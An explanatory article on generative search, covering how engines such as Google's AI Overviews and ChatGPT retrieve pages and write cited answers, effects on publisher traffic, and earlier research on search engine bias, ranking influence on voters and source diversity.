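# When a Generated Answer Replaces a Page of Search Results

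## What changes when a search engine writes the answer?

A search engine finds web pages that match the words a person types. For about thirty years, search engines showed them as a ranked list of links. Since 2023, several have also used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write an answer, usually from a handful of retrieved pages. This is generative search, and the text it produces is a generated answer.

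Google, which runs the most widely used search engine, offers generated answers in two forms. The AI Overview appears on the ordinary results page, usually above the links. AI Mode is a separate interface where the answer is the main result and the user can ask follow-up questions. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app, the start-up Perplexity and the Chinese search engine Baidu also use web pages to answer questions.

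### The results page

Google's crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, copy pages into an index. When someone enters a query, a ranking system picks matching pages from the index and puts them in order. The unpaid links selected this way are called organic results. Each normally has a title, an address and a snippet, a line or two of text from the page. Sponsored results are advertisements. Advertisers bid for them in an auction and usually pay when someone clicks.

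An AI Overview adds a block of new prose with citations, which are links presented as the sources for that prose. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google sells ads above or below the block in more than 200 markets, and English-language ads inside it in twelve countries, including the United States and India. Google matches the ads inside the block to the text of the answer as well as to the query. Advertisers can neither request nor decline that position.

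### One query, two ways

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) shows what Google returned for "why is python so popular in machine learning". The page had an AI Overview at the top and the usual ten or so links below it.

When a search returns only links, Google already has a good deal of influence because it selects ten pages and puts them in order. The reader then opens a page or two, perhaps finds that one writer stresses the free code libraries and another the simple syntax, decides which explanation is better, and reaches a conclusion in their own words. A reader who stops before opening a page has only the snippets on the results page.

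Although a page of search results lets people compare sources, few compare much in practice. Kirsten and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rarely looked past the tenth result and often didn't look past the third. The old results page may therefore be a poor model of careful research.

To generate an answer, Google's system selects pages, combines their content and writes the conclusion. Readers see that conclusion first and can stop there. They can still open the cited sources, but mainly to check the answer rather than to find it. A search snippet repeats a publisher's text, whereas a sentence in an AI Overview may not appear on any of the cited pages, and the same query can produce different text the next time.

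The number of links in a generated answer varies much more than the number on a results page. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 and found that a typical AI Overview had 9 links, close to the 10 on a results page. But about 2% of the queries produced more than 30 links, including open-ended ones such as "What jobs will AI agents replace?", and 15% of the overviews had two or fewer. When the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-4o model decide whether to search, its typical answer had no links.

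The system may also choose one meaning of an ambiguous question. The same researchers asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, and the AI Overview made one mistake. It gave the capital of Georgia as Atlanta, the capital of the American state, when the researchers meant the country. A list of links would probably have included pages about both places, and the reader would have noticed the ambiguity.

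### Why publishers let search engines copy their pages

A search engine can only rank pages that it has fetched. Publishers, meaning anyone who puts their own material on a website, from newspapers to hobby forums, can ask it not to fetch certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Most publishers have let Google fetch their pages because it sends them readers. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, describe the dependence as mutual, since search engines need outside content to respond to queries and publishers need search engines for visibility and new users.

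Search engines usually don't pay publishers for using their pages. Publishers instead receive referral traffic, the visits that reach a website through a link on another service, and earn money from those visits through advertising, subscriptions or sales. Snippets suited this exchange fairly well because they were long enough to show that a page was relevant but mostly too short to replace it.

A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no outside website. Such searches are much older than generative search, and many of them harm nobody. Someone who wants the time in Tokyo, for example, has little reason to visit a website. Zero-click searches become a problem when the answer draws on work that a publisher paid for, because Google has the material and the reader has the information, but the publisher gets no visit. How often generated answers cause this has to be measured, and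 the size of the loss depends on which visits would otherwise have happened.

Sites also could not easily refuse to appear in generated answers. For most of the life of AI Overviews, Rijo recounts, the same crawler rules governed ordinary results and AI features. A site could restrict its snippets or withdraw from the index, but it could not opt out of the generated answers alone. Google began testing a control for this in June 2026, under pressure from the UK's competition regulator. The control applies to a whole site, and sites are included unless they opt out.

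Google says the exchange still works. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Liz Reid, then Google's head of Search, described total organic clicks as "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier (Reid, 2025). In July 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the AI features in Search were sending websites "billions of clicks" every week (Pichai, 2026).

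Neither statement gives the share of searches that end in a visit. Google also reports that people are searching more, so total visits could hold steady while each search yields fewer of them. A steady total could also hide large losses at some sites and gains at others. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that in December 2026 Google began to include clicks and click-through rates from both features in Search Console, its free reporting tool for websites. Site owners can now see these figures for their own sites, but only Google has the total across all sites.

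### From ranked links to AI Mode

Google started putting answers on the results page well before it used language models to write them. In 2012 it introduced knowledge panels, boxes of facts about a person, place or organisation that it fills from a database. In 2014 it added featured snippets, passages that it copies from a single web page and displays above the other results, with a link. People can stop searching once they read a snippet, but its words still come from one identifiable publisher.

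OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at first without access to the web. Perplexity launched the next month. Its service searched the web and wrote a short answer with numbered citations. In February 2023, Microsoft added Bing Chat, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot.

Google introduced its own version, Search Generative Experience, in May 2023 as an experiment that users had to join. It renamed the feature AI Overviews and launched it to users in the United States in May 2024. Within days people were sharing its mistakes. The best known, a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza, came from an old forum post. According to Rijo's summary, Reid replied that the system had misread some queries and pages, and that the web had little good material on some subjects. Reid also reported that the answers broke Google's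 content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. Policy violations are a much narrower category than wrong answers, so this rate does not measure accuracy.

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. Google opened AI Mode to users in the United States in May 2025 and expanded it around the world that October. By July 2026, Pichai was calling AI Overviews and AI Mode "one seamless Search experience". Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Pichai said on the October earnings call that Google was merging both with traditional Search. The boundary between the page of links and the chatbot is therefore moving, and a measurement of AI Mode from early 2026 may apply to a rather different product from the one people use at the end of the year.

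### How many people use it

Google said that AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Most of these people searched as usual and got an overview without choosing the feature. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives two estimates, which put the share of queries with an overview between 43% and 48%.

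AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users, again by Google's count, but a monthly user may have opened it only once. Its share of searches better shows how much people use it. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, based on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. The average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

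Other estimates are very different. Datos, a research company that follows a panel of desktop users, put AI Mode's share in the United States below 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026, as PPC Land reported. Datos and Similarweb have different panels and may count different things, so comparing their figures would not give a growth rate. The direction of change is clearer than its size. Similarweb's mid-year review, *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), described AI Mode as levelling off and starting to soften, but the company's October data made that description out of date within months.

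Google says the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one, and Kanchwala reports that one in five AI Mode queries involves voice, an image or a document. A long query can include a budget, a medical history or a list of things already tried. Publishers are unlikely to have written a page that fits those exact details, which is part of the appeal of a generated answer.

Outside Google Search, ChatGPT is still the largest service, though its lead has shrunk. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Gemini's share rose from under 9% to between 27% and 28%, and that of Anthropic's Claude rose from about 2% to nearly 9%. ChatGPT's visits stayed roughly flat while the market grew. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, as Rijo reports in *Gemini app gains 350m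 users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

These figures are not shares of search, because people also use chatbots to write, program and talk. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT cited web sources for only about 6.8% of prompts in the United States in May 2026. (AI Mode's share of searches is the same number by coincidence.) Because it is difficult to separate search from other chatbot use, one usage report has dropped its comparison between search engines and AI used for search, as Southern (2026) describes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

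Most chatbot users still use Google. *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026) cites Similarweb data showing that 461 million of ChatGPT's 494 million users between March and May 2026 also used Google. For now, changes to Google's results page probably matter more to publishers than people leaving Google.

Google intends to go further. In October Pichai said that agentic features, which carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases for the user, were coming to Search next. An internal document obtained by Business Insider describes the plan for 2027 and beyond as a "personal knowledge agent" with access to the user's apps and preferences. *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’* (McNeal, 2026) quotes the plan's aim of keeping people informed on a subject "even if no one has written about the topic before". Google may drop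 parts of this leaked plan. If Google carries it out, some generated text will have no corresponding article for a reader to visit.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about generated answers often slide from one of these questions to another:

- Which sources does the system use? Researchers can count the sites behind an answer and see how evenly it draws on them, which is its source diversity.
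- Does the answer credit them correctly? A link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it. Claim fidelity is the degree to which the cited pages support what the answer says.
- What do readers take in? An answer may cite twelve sites to a person who reads its first line. Exposure diversity concerns the variety of information that people actually see, and measuring it requires data on people as well as on answers.
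- Who receives the visit? This is a matter of clicks, and a publisher whose work shaped the answer may get none.

A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, an AI Overview could draw on many small sites and represent each of them fairly, but send no readers to any of them.

Visits can also go to a site other than the source. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced footnote-style citations in ChatGPT with clickable brand names. Similarweb found that the share of visits from ChatGPT that went to homepages then rose from 26–29% to 62–63%. A company named in an answer about running shoes can gain a visitor while the magazine that tested the shoes gets none.

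## What did research on ranked search results show about bias?

Researchers were arguing about which websites search engines favoured long before those engines wrote answers. They used the term "search engine bias" for a systematic tendency to include or promote some sites over others. The term is hard to define precisely because any ranking has to put something first, and much of the early debate was about whether this favouritism was a fault at all.

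### Conduit, editor or adviser

Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines systematically left out certain sites and kinds of site, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and gave others prominence at their expense. They considered this a political issue as well as a technical one. People had supported the Web's growth partly because anyone could publish on it, but that openness means little if nobody can find what is published.

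At the time, search engines missed many pages. *Searching Web Equality*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, cites a 1999 study in which no leading search engine had indexed more than 16% of the Web's estimated 800 million pages, and all the engines together covered 42%. Yahoo!, where human editors compiled a directory, accepted roughly one in four submitted pages. Pages that were included competed for the ten places on the first page of results. Links from other well-connected sites helped a page both to be included and to rank higher, which gave popular and wealthy sites an advantage. The companies kept their exact rules secret. Introna and Nissenbaum wanted them to disclose the rules and develop more egalitarian ways of searching, and doubted that competition alone would fix the problem.

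Eric Goldman, a law professor, accepted in 2006 that search engines were biased but thought the bias necessary and desirable, since an engine with no preference among pages would be useless. InformIT's *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, a short version of the argument, describes search engines as media companies that make editorial choices to satisfy an audience. Software sorts the results, but people decide which factors it counts and how heavily, and they sometimes intervene by hand. In November 2005, for example, Google responded to searches for the word "Jew" with a notice about the offensive results.

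Goldman also expected personalised results to ease many of the concerns about bias. This prediction has not held up well. *Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019) cites earlier work in which a user's location changed results mostly for local services, such as "pizza" and "airport", and much less for politicians or controversial topics.

A stronger argument is that people abandon a search engine whose results don't help them. Goldman (2011), in *“Revisiting Search Engine Bias” Article Now Online*, supports it with a test in which researchers changed only the top advertisement on a results page. Of the people who saw a relevant ad, 75% said they would use the engine again for a similar search, compared with 5% of those who saw a less relevant ad. However, searchers can't see that a good page is missing the way these participants could see a bad ad. Goldman conceded that the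 argument does not fully answer this concern.

In 2013, James Grimmelmann, another law professor, sorted these positions into three theories in *What to Do About Google?*, published in Communications of the ACM. His example is an expensive French restaurant that Google moves from first place to hundredth in a search for nearby restaurants. If Google is a conduit, like a telephone network, it owes the restaurant fair treatment. If it is an editor, like one at a magazine, the order is a matter of its own judgment and there is no correct order. If it is an adviser, like a hotel concierge, the question is whether the people searching wanted French food or a grilled cheese sandwich.

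Grimmelmann preferred the adviser theory because it puts users first. Under this theory, Google may list its own flight search at the top when people are likely to find it useful, but it may not accept secret payments for a recommendation or promote its own pages when it knows users would prefer others.

The choice of theory can decide a lawsuit. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com*, New York residents who promoted democracy in China alleged that Baidu had removed their sites from its American results at the Chinese government's request. A federal court accepted the editor theory and treated Baidu's listing decisions as protected speech. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises the court's reliance on analogy. Grimmelmann's test would have required the court to ask whether people searching Baidu wanted to find those sites.

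### Do popular sites become more popular?

Introna and Nissenbaum's worry about well-connected sites became a mathematical argument once Google had made links central to ranking. Google's original measure, PageRank, gives each page a score based on the pages that link to it:

PR(p) = d + (1 − d) × [PR(p₁)/c₁ + … + PR(pₘ)/cₘ]

Here p₁ to pₘ are the pages that link to page p, and c₁ to cₘ are the numbers of links on those pages. The constant d allows for people who stop following links and jump to a random page. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

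Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, described how a ranking of this kind could feed on itself:

1. Many sites link to a page, so the search engine puts it near the top.
2. More people see the page and open it.
3. Some of them link to it from their own sites.
4. The new links raise the page further. A new page that few people have seen gains no links and stays near the bottom.

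Researchers copied 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to about 7.8 million pages. The 20% of pages that started with the most links received about 70% of the new ones, while the bottom 60% received virtually none. Popular pages might have gained these links without search engines, so the data could not show how much search engines contributed.

Cho and Roy compared two models of how people find pages. In one, people only follow links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity. In the other, people only use a search engine. Data from AltaVista, an early search engine, suggested that clicks were roughly proportional to rank to the power −3/2. Rank was in turn proportional to PageRank to the same power. Together, these relationships make visits proportional to popularity to the power 9/4. If 90% of people like one page and 10% like another, the first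 gets 9 times as many visits in the link-following model and 140 times as many in the search model.

The difference is much larger for a page that starts out almost unknown. Cho and Roy imagined a page that every visitor would like but that only one person in 100 million liked at the start. It took 66 times as long to become popular in the search model.

That figure depends on the strong assumption that everyone uses one search engine and sees the same pages in the same order. Cho and Roy suggested reading the model as a description of a single query, such as "XML".

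In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006), Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues checked the prediction against real traffic. They collected link counts and visits for 28,164 sites, most of them chosen at random. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many incoming links as another should get about ten times the traffic. With the popularity loop, it should get between 63 and 178 times as much. Over much of the range, the actual figure was about six times.

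The likely reason is that people search for different things. A page about repairing one model of accordion competes only with the few pages that match the query. It can rank millions of places down on the Web as a whole and still come first for that query. When Fortunato and colleagues added realistic variation in the number of matching pages to the search model, it closely reproduced the traffic pattern.

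Their traffic data came from users of a browser toolbar and included visits unrelated to search. They also mention another possible explanation, that people prefer to link to pages that search engines do not already show at the top. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that search inevitably sends all traffic to a few sites.

Both papers can be right, because a new page may be stuck below established ones for a common query even though small sites do fairly well across all queries combined. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues proposed making the order of results partly random so that new pages would sometimes get a chance to be seen.

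### Can the order of results change a vote?

Rankings may also influence what people believe. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments in the United States and India. Undecided voters stated which candidate they preferred before and after using a mock search engine. The researchers varied the order of the results so that pages favouring one candidate came first.

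Biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In an experiment with 2,150 people in India during the 2014 national election, the shift was 24.5%. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

Noticing the bias did not necessarily protect people from it. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* describes a large American experiment in which 8.6% of participants noticed the bias, and their preferences shifted further on average than everyone else's. They may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as reading the results more closely, so this does not show that awareness makes the effect stronger.

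The main dispute is about the size of the shift. AlgorithmWatch's *Watching the watchers* objects that Epstein and Robertson added up the effects of favouring each candidate in turn. In a hypothetical race where a favourable ranking wins any of three candidates an extra 3% of voters, this method gives 9%, but a search engine cannot favour all three at once, so no candidate gains more than 3%. AlgorithmWatch calculated that the individual effects in the most realistic study were between 2% and 4%.

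An effect of that size could still decide a close election. But the participants were undecided and searched in one controlled session, while voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, television and the candidates.

### What people are shown and what they choose

The experiments show what a biased ranking could do. Trielli and Diakopoulos studied what Google actually displayed by auditing its Top Stories box, which showed three news articles at a time on the results page. Each day from 30 October to 30 November 2017, they chose queries about politics, crime and other public affairs from Google's list of trending stories. A program then ran each query once a minute for 24 hours in a browser with no search history. The audit covered 188 different queries and recorded 927,494 article appearances.

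A few publishers dominated the results. Of the 678 sources that appeared, 20 accounted for 52.1% of appearances, and CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* alone accounted for 23.0%. This was partly because some publishers appeared for many different queries, including CNN, which appeared for 106. But a few publishers also dominated the results for some individual queries. A search for Rex Tillerson, then the US secretary of state, returned articles from 38 sources over the day, but the *Times* and CNN accounted for three-quarters of the appearances.

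Trielli and Diakopoulos also found that 62.4% of appearances came from sources popular with left-leaning readers, 11.3% from sources popular with right-leaning readers, and the rest from sources they had no rating for. Some of the imbalance reflected what publishers produced. In a large database of news articles on the same queries, left-leaning sources supplied 2.2 times as many articles as right-leaning ones, compared with 3.2 times as many in the Top Stories box. The comparison is rough because most articles in the database came from unrated sources. The ratings are based on which Facebook users shared a source and don't directly measure what an article argued.

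An audit of this kind measures source diversity, the range of sources available, but not exposure diversity, the range people actually read. The distinction comes from media policy research and is associated with Philip Napoli. It has a third category, content diversity, which is the range of ideas in the material.

How much exposure diversity is desirable depends on its purpose, as Natali Helberger and others have argued. If the aim is to let people choose freely, they need real alternatives but may ignore them. If the aim is public debate, people should also come across opinions they would not have looked for.

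To separate what a search engine shows people from what they choose to read, researchers need to record both the results people see and the links they follow. Robertson and colleagues did this in 2018 and 2020 for a study first circulated as *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) and published in 2023. They found that differences in the partisan news Google showed to different people were small and inconsistent, and came at least partly from people's ages and queries.

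People's choices differed more clearly by party. On a scale from −1 for left-leaning news to 1 for right-leaning news, strong Republicans' overall choices were 0.10 further right than those of independents in 2018 and 0.08 further right in 2020. Strong Democrats' choices were 0.10 further left than those of independents in 2018 and 0.03 further left in 2020. These gaps are modest, but they remained after the researchers accounted for demographics and other factors. They suggest that users' own selections contributed more to partisan differences than Google's results did.

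Search may even bring people with different politics to the same news sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared people's visits to news sites through Google Search with their other visits. Participants placed themselves on a political scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated the variance of these scores within each site's audience. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for the others. However, this measures the mix of people at each site, and two readers with opposite politics can visit the same site while each still reads a narrow range of news.

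### Counting attention instead of links

People pay most attention to the top search results, so a page of ten links does not give a reader ten equal sources. Position-weighted exposure corrects for this by weighting each source by the share of attention its position receives. The effective number of sources is then 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If ten sources received equal attention, their effective number would be ten.

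The table compares two lists of ten links with an answer that has three visible citations. The shares for the gentle list and the answer are invented. Those for the steep list follow the click pattern that Fortunato and colleagues found in 7 million AltaVista queries from 2001.

| What the reader sees | Share of attention by position (%) | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ten links, gentle decline | 30, 18, 12, 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 6.1 |
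| Ten links, steep decline | 53, 18, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3.0 |
| Answer with three citations | 50, 30, 20 | 2.6 |

The list has more than three times as many sources as the answer, but this advantage almost disappears after accounting for the steep decline. Counting links can therefore greatly exaggerate how much variety people lose when an answer replaces a list.

It can also understate the loss, because the table covers only the attention that goes to sources. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that readers give 80% of their attention to the generated text and 20% to the citations. The three cited sites then receive 10%, 6% and 4% of the total. Readers learn mainly from the text, so if two of the sites disagree and the text includes only one side, readers see only that side, even though the page links to both. A measure of exposure for a generated answer has to include the claims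 in the text and their order.

### When there is only one answer

This problem was already visible in featured snippets and voice assistants. Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein described it in *The Dilemma of the Direct Answer* (2020) as a trade-off between convenience and diligence. A single answer saves people the work of opening and comparing pages. Little is lost if they only want the height of a mountain, but on a contested question, such as whether a diet is healthy, comparing pages is how they would discover that sources disagree. Voice makes the problem worse because an assistant that reads out one reply usually gives no sign that there were others.

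Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested direct answers in three experiments with 1,736 people in the United States. Participants read basic information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, then received answers from a box above the search results or from a voice assistant. Biased answers in both forms influenced participants' opinions and voting preferences. The researchers chose an unfamiliar election so that participants would be undecided. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how far an answer could sway someone with a settled view.

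Even so, they suggest that the influence Epstein and Robertson found does not require a list. The older work on inclusion and editorial judgment also applies to generated answers that use web pages. A page that the system never retrieves cannot inform the answer, just as an unindexed page could not appear in search results in 2000. Goldman's point that people build their judgments into the software now applies to the wording of answers as well as the order of results.

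The popularity loop is harder to apply to generated answers because it depends on visits. In Cho and Roy's account, people open a page, like it and link to it. If they stop at the generated answer, a page could inform thousands of answers without gaining a link. Well-linked pages may still have an advantage in retrieval, but we can't infer the size of that advantage from the figure of 66. Fortunato and colleagues' more hopeful result also depends on clicks. Longer and more specific questions should help specialised pages if the system retrieves different pages for them, but those pages will gain readers only if people click through.

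Goldman's market argument is also somewhat weaker for generated answers. People can often tell at a glance that a link is irrelevant, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out an important view.

Robertson and colleagues' finding depends most directly on a list of results, since it compares the links people saw with the ones they picked. A Democrat and a Republican who receive the same generated answer make no such choice unless they go on to the sources. They might end up with more similar information than before. Or they might phrase their questions differently and receive answers that suit each of them, so that the selection happens when they write the query instead of when they click.

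## How does a search engine produce a sourced answer?

In generative search, a language model usually rewrites a person's query as one or more new searches, which is partly why the wording of the query matters. The system then retrieves and ranks pages, picks passages, writes the answer and adds links. Companies describe these steps in outline but publish few numbers, so researchers mostly have to submit queries and study the results.

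### What the model has learned and what it looks up

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short word or a piece of one. It learns to do this from a huge amount of text, mostly from public web pages. Training leaves a good deal of information in the model, but not as a copy of the text that it could look up.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained the limits of this kind of knowledge in a ruling on Google's search monopoly. A model is fairly accurate on facts that appeared often in its training data and less accurate on obscure ones. It has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data end. For example, a model with a cutoff of October 2024 could not answer a question about Taylor Swift's 2025 engagement. Retraining takes weeks or months, which is too slow for news. When a model lacks a fact,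 it may still produce a plausible but false statement, known as a hallucination.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces these problems. The system searches an outside collection, such as an index of the web, and gives the model text from the results along with the question. The model then uses both to write an answer. RAG is one form of grounding, which means tying a model's output to outside information, though companies often use the two terms interchangeably.

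A model using RAG can still draw on what it learned in training, so a sentence in a sourced answer may come from a retrieved page, from training or from both. The reader usually can't tell which.

Kirsten and colleagues compared how much different systems rely on each. Their queries included 1,000 real Bing searches, 1,750 questions from ChatGPT conversations, and smaller sets on politics, science, shopping and trending topics. They sent these to ordinary Google Search and five generative systems. Two of the five used OpenAI's GPT-4o. One always searched, while the other could answer without searching.

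The version that could choose whether to search ran no searches on the 249 questions about capitals and answered them all correctly. The other systems collected four to nine links per question on average and could at most match that score.

The result was the opposite for trending topics. The researchers listed the main concepts for each query and checked how many each system mentioned. The GPT-4o version that could choose whether to search covered 51% of them, compared with 72% for the version that always searched and 67% for Google's ordinary results. When the researchers asked for the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton, who had just died, the version with the choice answered that he was alive. Skipping the search saves time and money, but it is reliable only if the system can detect when its knowledge is out of date.

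Those models were from 2025, and newer counts of sources vary widely. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked 651 questions about American home internet every day from June to September 2026. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) covers a broader set of real queries.

| Service | Kirsten and colleagues, 2025 | Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026 | Chen and Koudas, 2026 |
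|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 with optional search, 4 with compulsory search | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini | 9 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 7.9 | 0.3 |

*Typical or average number of links per answer.*

Chen and Koudas used small models through an API, an interface for software rather than people, which probably explains some of the difference. In their data, 96% of Perplexity's answers and 31% of ChatGPT's had no citations. Citation rates measured on one version of a service are a poor guide to other versions.

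### From the question to the candidate pages

The first decision differs between Google and ChatGPT. Google shows its ordinary results either way, so its systems only decide whether to add an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an overview appears only when the systems determine that it is "additive to classic Search". ChatGPT produces an answer either way, so the decision is whether to search the web first. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may search automatically when current information would help, and users can also tell it to search.

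*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that ChatGPT ran a search for 20 of 80 real user requests, including 18 of the 23 commercial requests but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small, covers four industries and comes from Tannenbaum's employer, a company that tracks brands in AI answers.

If the system searches, it first writes the search queries. Google's method, query fan-out, turns one question into several related searches that run at the same time. ChatGPT can also search in stages. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then use the results to write a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025".

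The new queries can include details the user did not type. ChatGPT may add a city based on the user's internet address, or the word "vegan" if it has saved that preference from an earlier conversation. AI Mode also takes details from earlier questions. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives the example of someone who compares cats and dogs and then asks, "Which one lives longer?" The system has to add "cats" and "dogs" to the query before it can search.

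Chen and Koudas could observe this step because the APIs show the searches a model writes. ChatGPT wrote new searches each time it received the same question, and often included brand names it had learned in training. A model's training can therefore influence what it searches for.

The next step is retrieval. For Google's AI features, a page has to be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet. Google describes the features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". According to the court ruling, Google grounds its Gemini models using FastSearch, which is faster than ordinary Search but retrieves fewer documents and produces lower-quality results. AI Overviews use a Gemini model, so FastSearch may be one reason their sources differ from the links below them.

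OpenAI sends some searches to outside companies. For business and university customers, these include Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. A court heard that quality problems with outside results led OpenAI to build its own index as well.

Retrieval strongly affects which pages an answer links to. In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned. Those searches seemed to match pages by meaning, and their results rarely coincided with Google's or Bing's. Among pages on the same website, differences in what ChatGPT's search retrieved explained 32% of the variation in how often it cited them, while page features such as length and headings explained 2.8%.

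### From the candidate pages to the answer

A search engine usually makes a quick first selection from a very large index, then reranks this smaller set of candidates by comparing them more carefully. It also has to choose passages, because a long page may contain only one useful paragraph and a model's input has limited space.

A Perplexity executive said in court that the company runs a search, identifies good sources, retrieves snippets from them and ranks the snippets. A language model then combines the snippets into an answer. Google's guide for website owners is vaguer. It says that Google's systems "review the specific information" on retrieved pages, but doesn't give the number of pages or passages.

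Running more searches does not always give the model more useful material. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites an evaluation in which extra searches found more relevant documents, but reranking and limited space could cancel the gain.

The order of the passages also affects which ones a model chooses, as Chen and Koudas found by giving models the same sources in different orders. In another experiment, when they changed the brand names of a set of products but kept the facts the same, ChatGPT ranked the products differently. In their main data, 46% of the brands ChatGPT mentioned had no supporting page. A brand can appear in an answer because the model learned its name in training, even if the search found nothing about it.

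Google says it designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support. For AI Mode, it also trains the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for statements that are likely to be accurate and supported by the input. These are design aims, which the finished answers may or may not meet.

A search engine can attach citations in two basic ways. The model can mark the source of a statement as it writes, or the system can look for a page that supports a statement already written. Google says its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", which suggests that at least some of its links are added the second way. Such a link may help a reader check a claim, but the page may have contributed nothing to the text.

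Finally, the system displays the answer and its links. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI Overview automatically shows three sources. Readers have to click "Show all" or a small link icon to see the rest. ChatGPT's Sources button can list other relevant links alongside the cited ones. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that people cannot turn AI Overviews off, but they can select the Web filter after searching to see only Google's links.

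### One query from start to finish

Google illustrates fan-out with the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Its systems might also search for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. The table follows the original query and these three searches. The counts are invented, except for the nine final links, three of them visible at first, which match a typical AI Overview in Kirsten and colleagues' study.

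| Step | Pages left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 80 results | Four searches return 20 results each |
| Combine | 55 | 25 results are repeats |
| Rerank | 20 | 35 pages fit the question less well |
| Pick passages | 12 | 8 pages have no passage that earns a place in the input |
| Write | 10 | The answer uses nothing from 2 pages |
| Cite | 8 | 2 pages inform the answer but receive no link |
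| Add support | 9 | A further search finds 1 new page that backs up a sentence |
| Display | 3 | 6 links stay hidden until the reader clicks |

The two uncited pages could still have contributed to the answer. Perhaps one recommends mowing high so that the grass shades out weeds, but the answer gives this advice once and links to another page that also recommends it. The second uncited page might explain that weeds return if the soil is compacted. The model therefore puts soil care before herbicides, but no sentence in the answer repeats the explanation, so there is no obvious place for a link.

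An outsider cannot distinguish these two pages from the 45 that the system retrieved and did not use. Their publishers would need a record of the model's input to do so, and even that would not show how much each passage influenced the wording. A lawn-care site may also have influenced the answer through the model's training, which would not show up in the search.

### Why the same question gets different answers

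If someone asks about the lawn again, the counts and the pages will probably change. Researchers often measure how much two lists of pages overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages the lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Two lists of ten that share eight pages contain twelve distinct pages, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months. The overlap score between the two sets of sources was 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.45 for Google's ordinary results. If each set had ten pages, roughly three would appear in both sets for the overviews and six for the ordinary results.

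Some of that change came from publishers adding and updating pages. To exclude this effect, Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment. The scores were 0.66 for AI Overviews, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.78 for ordinary results. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered the AI Overviews score to 0.55, while searching from a different American city made little difference.

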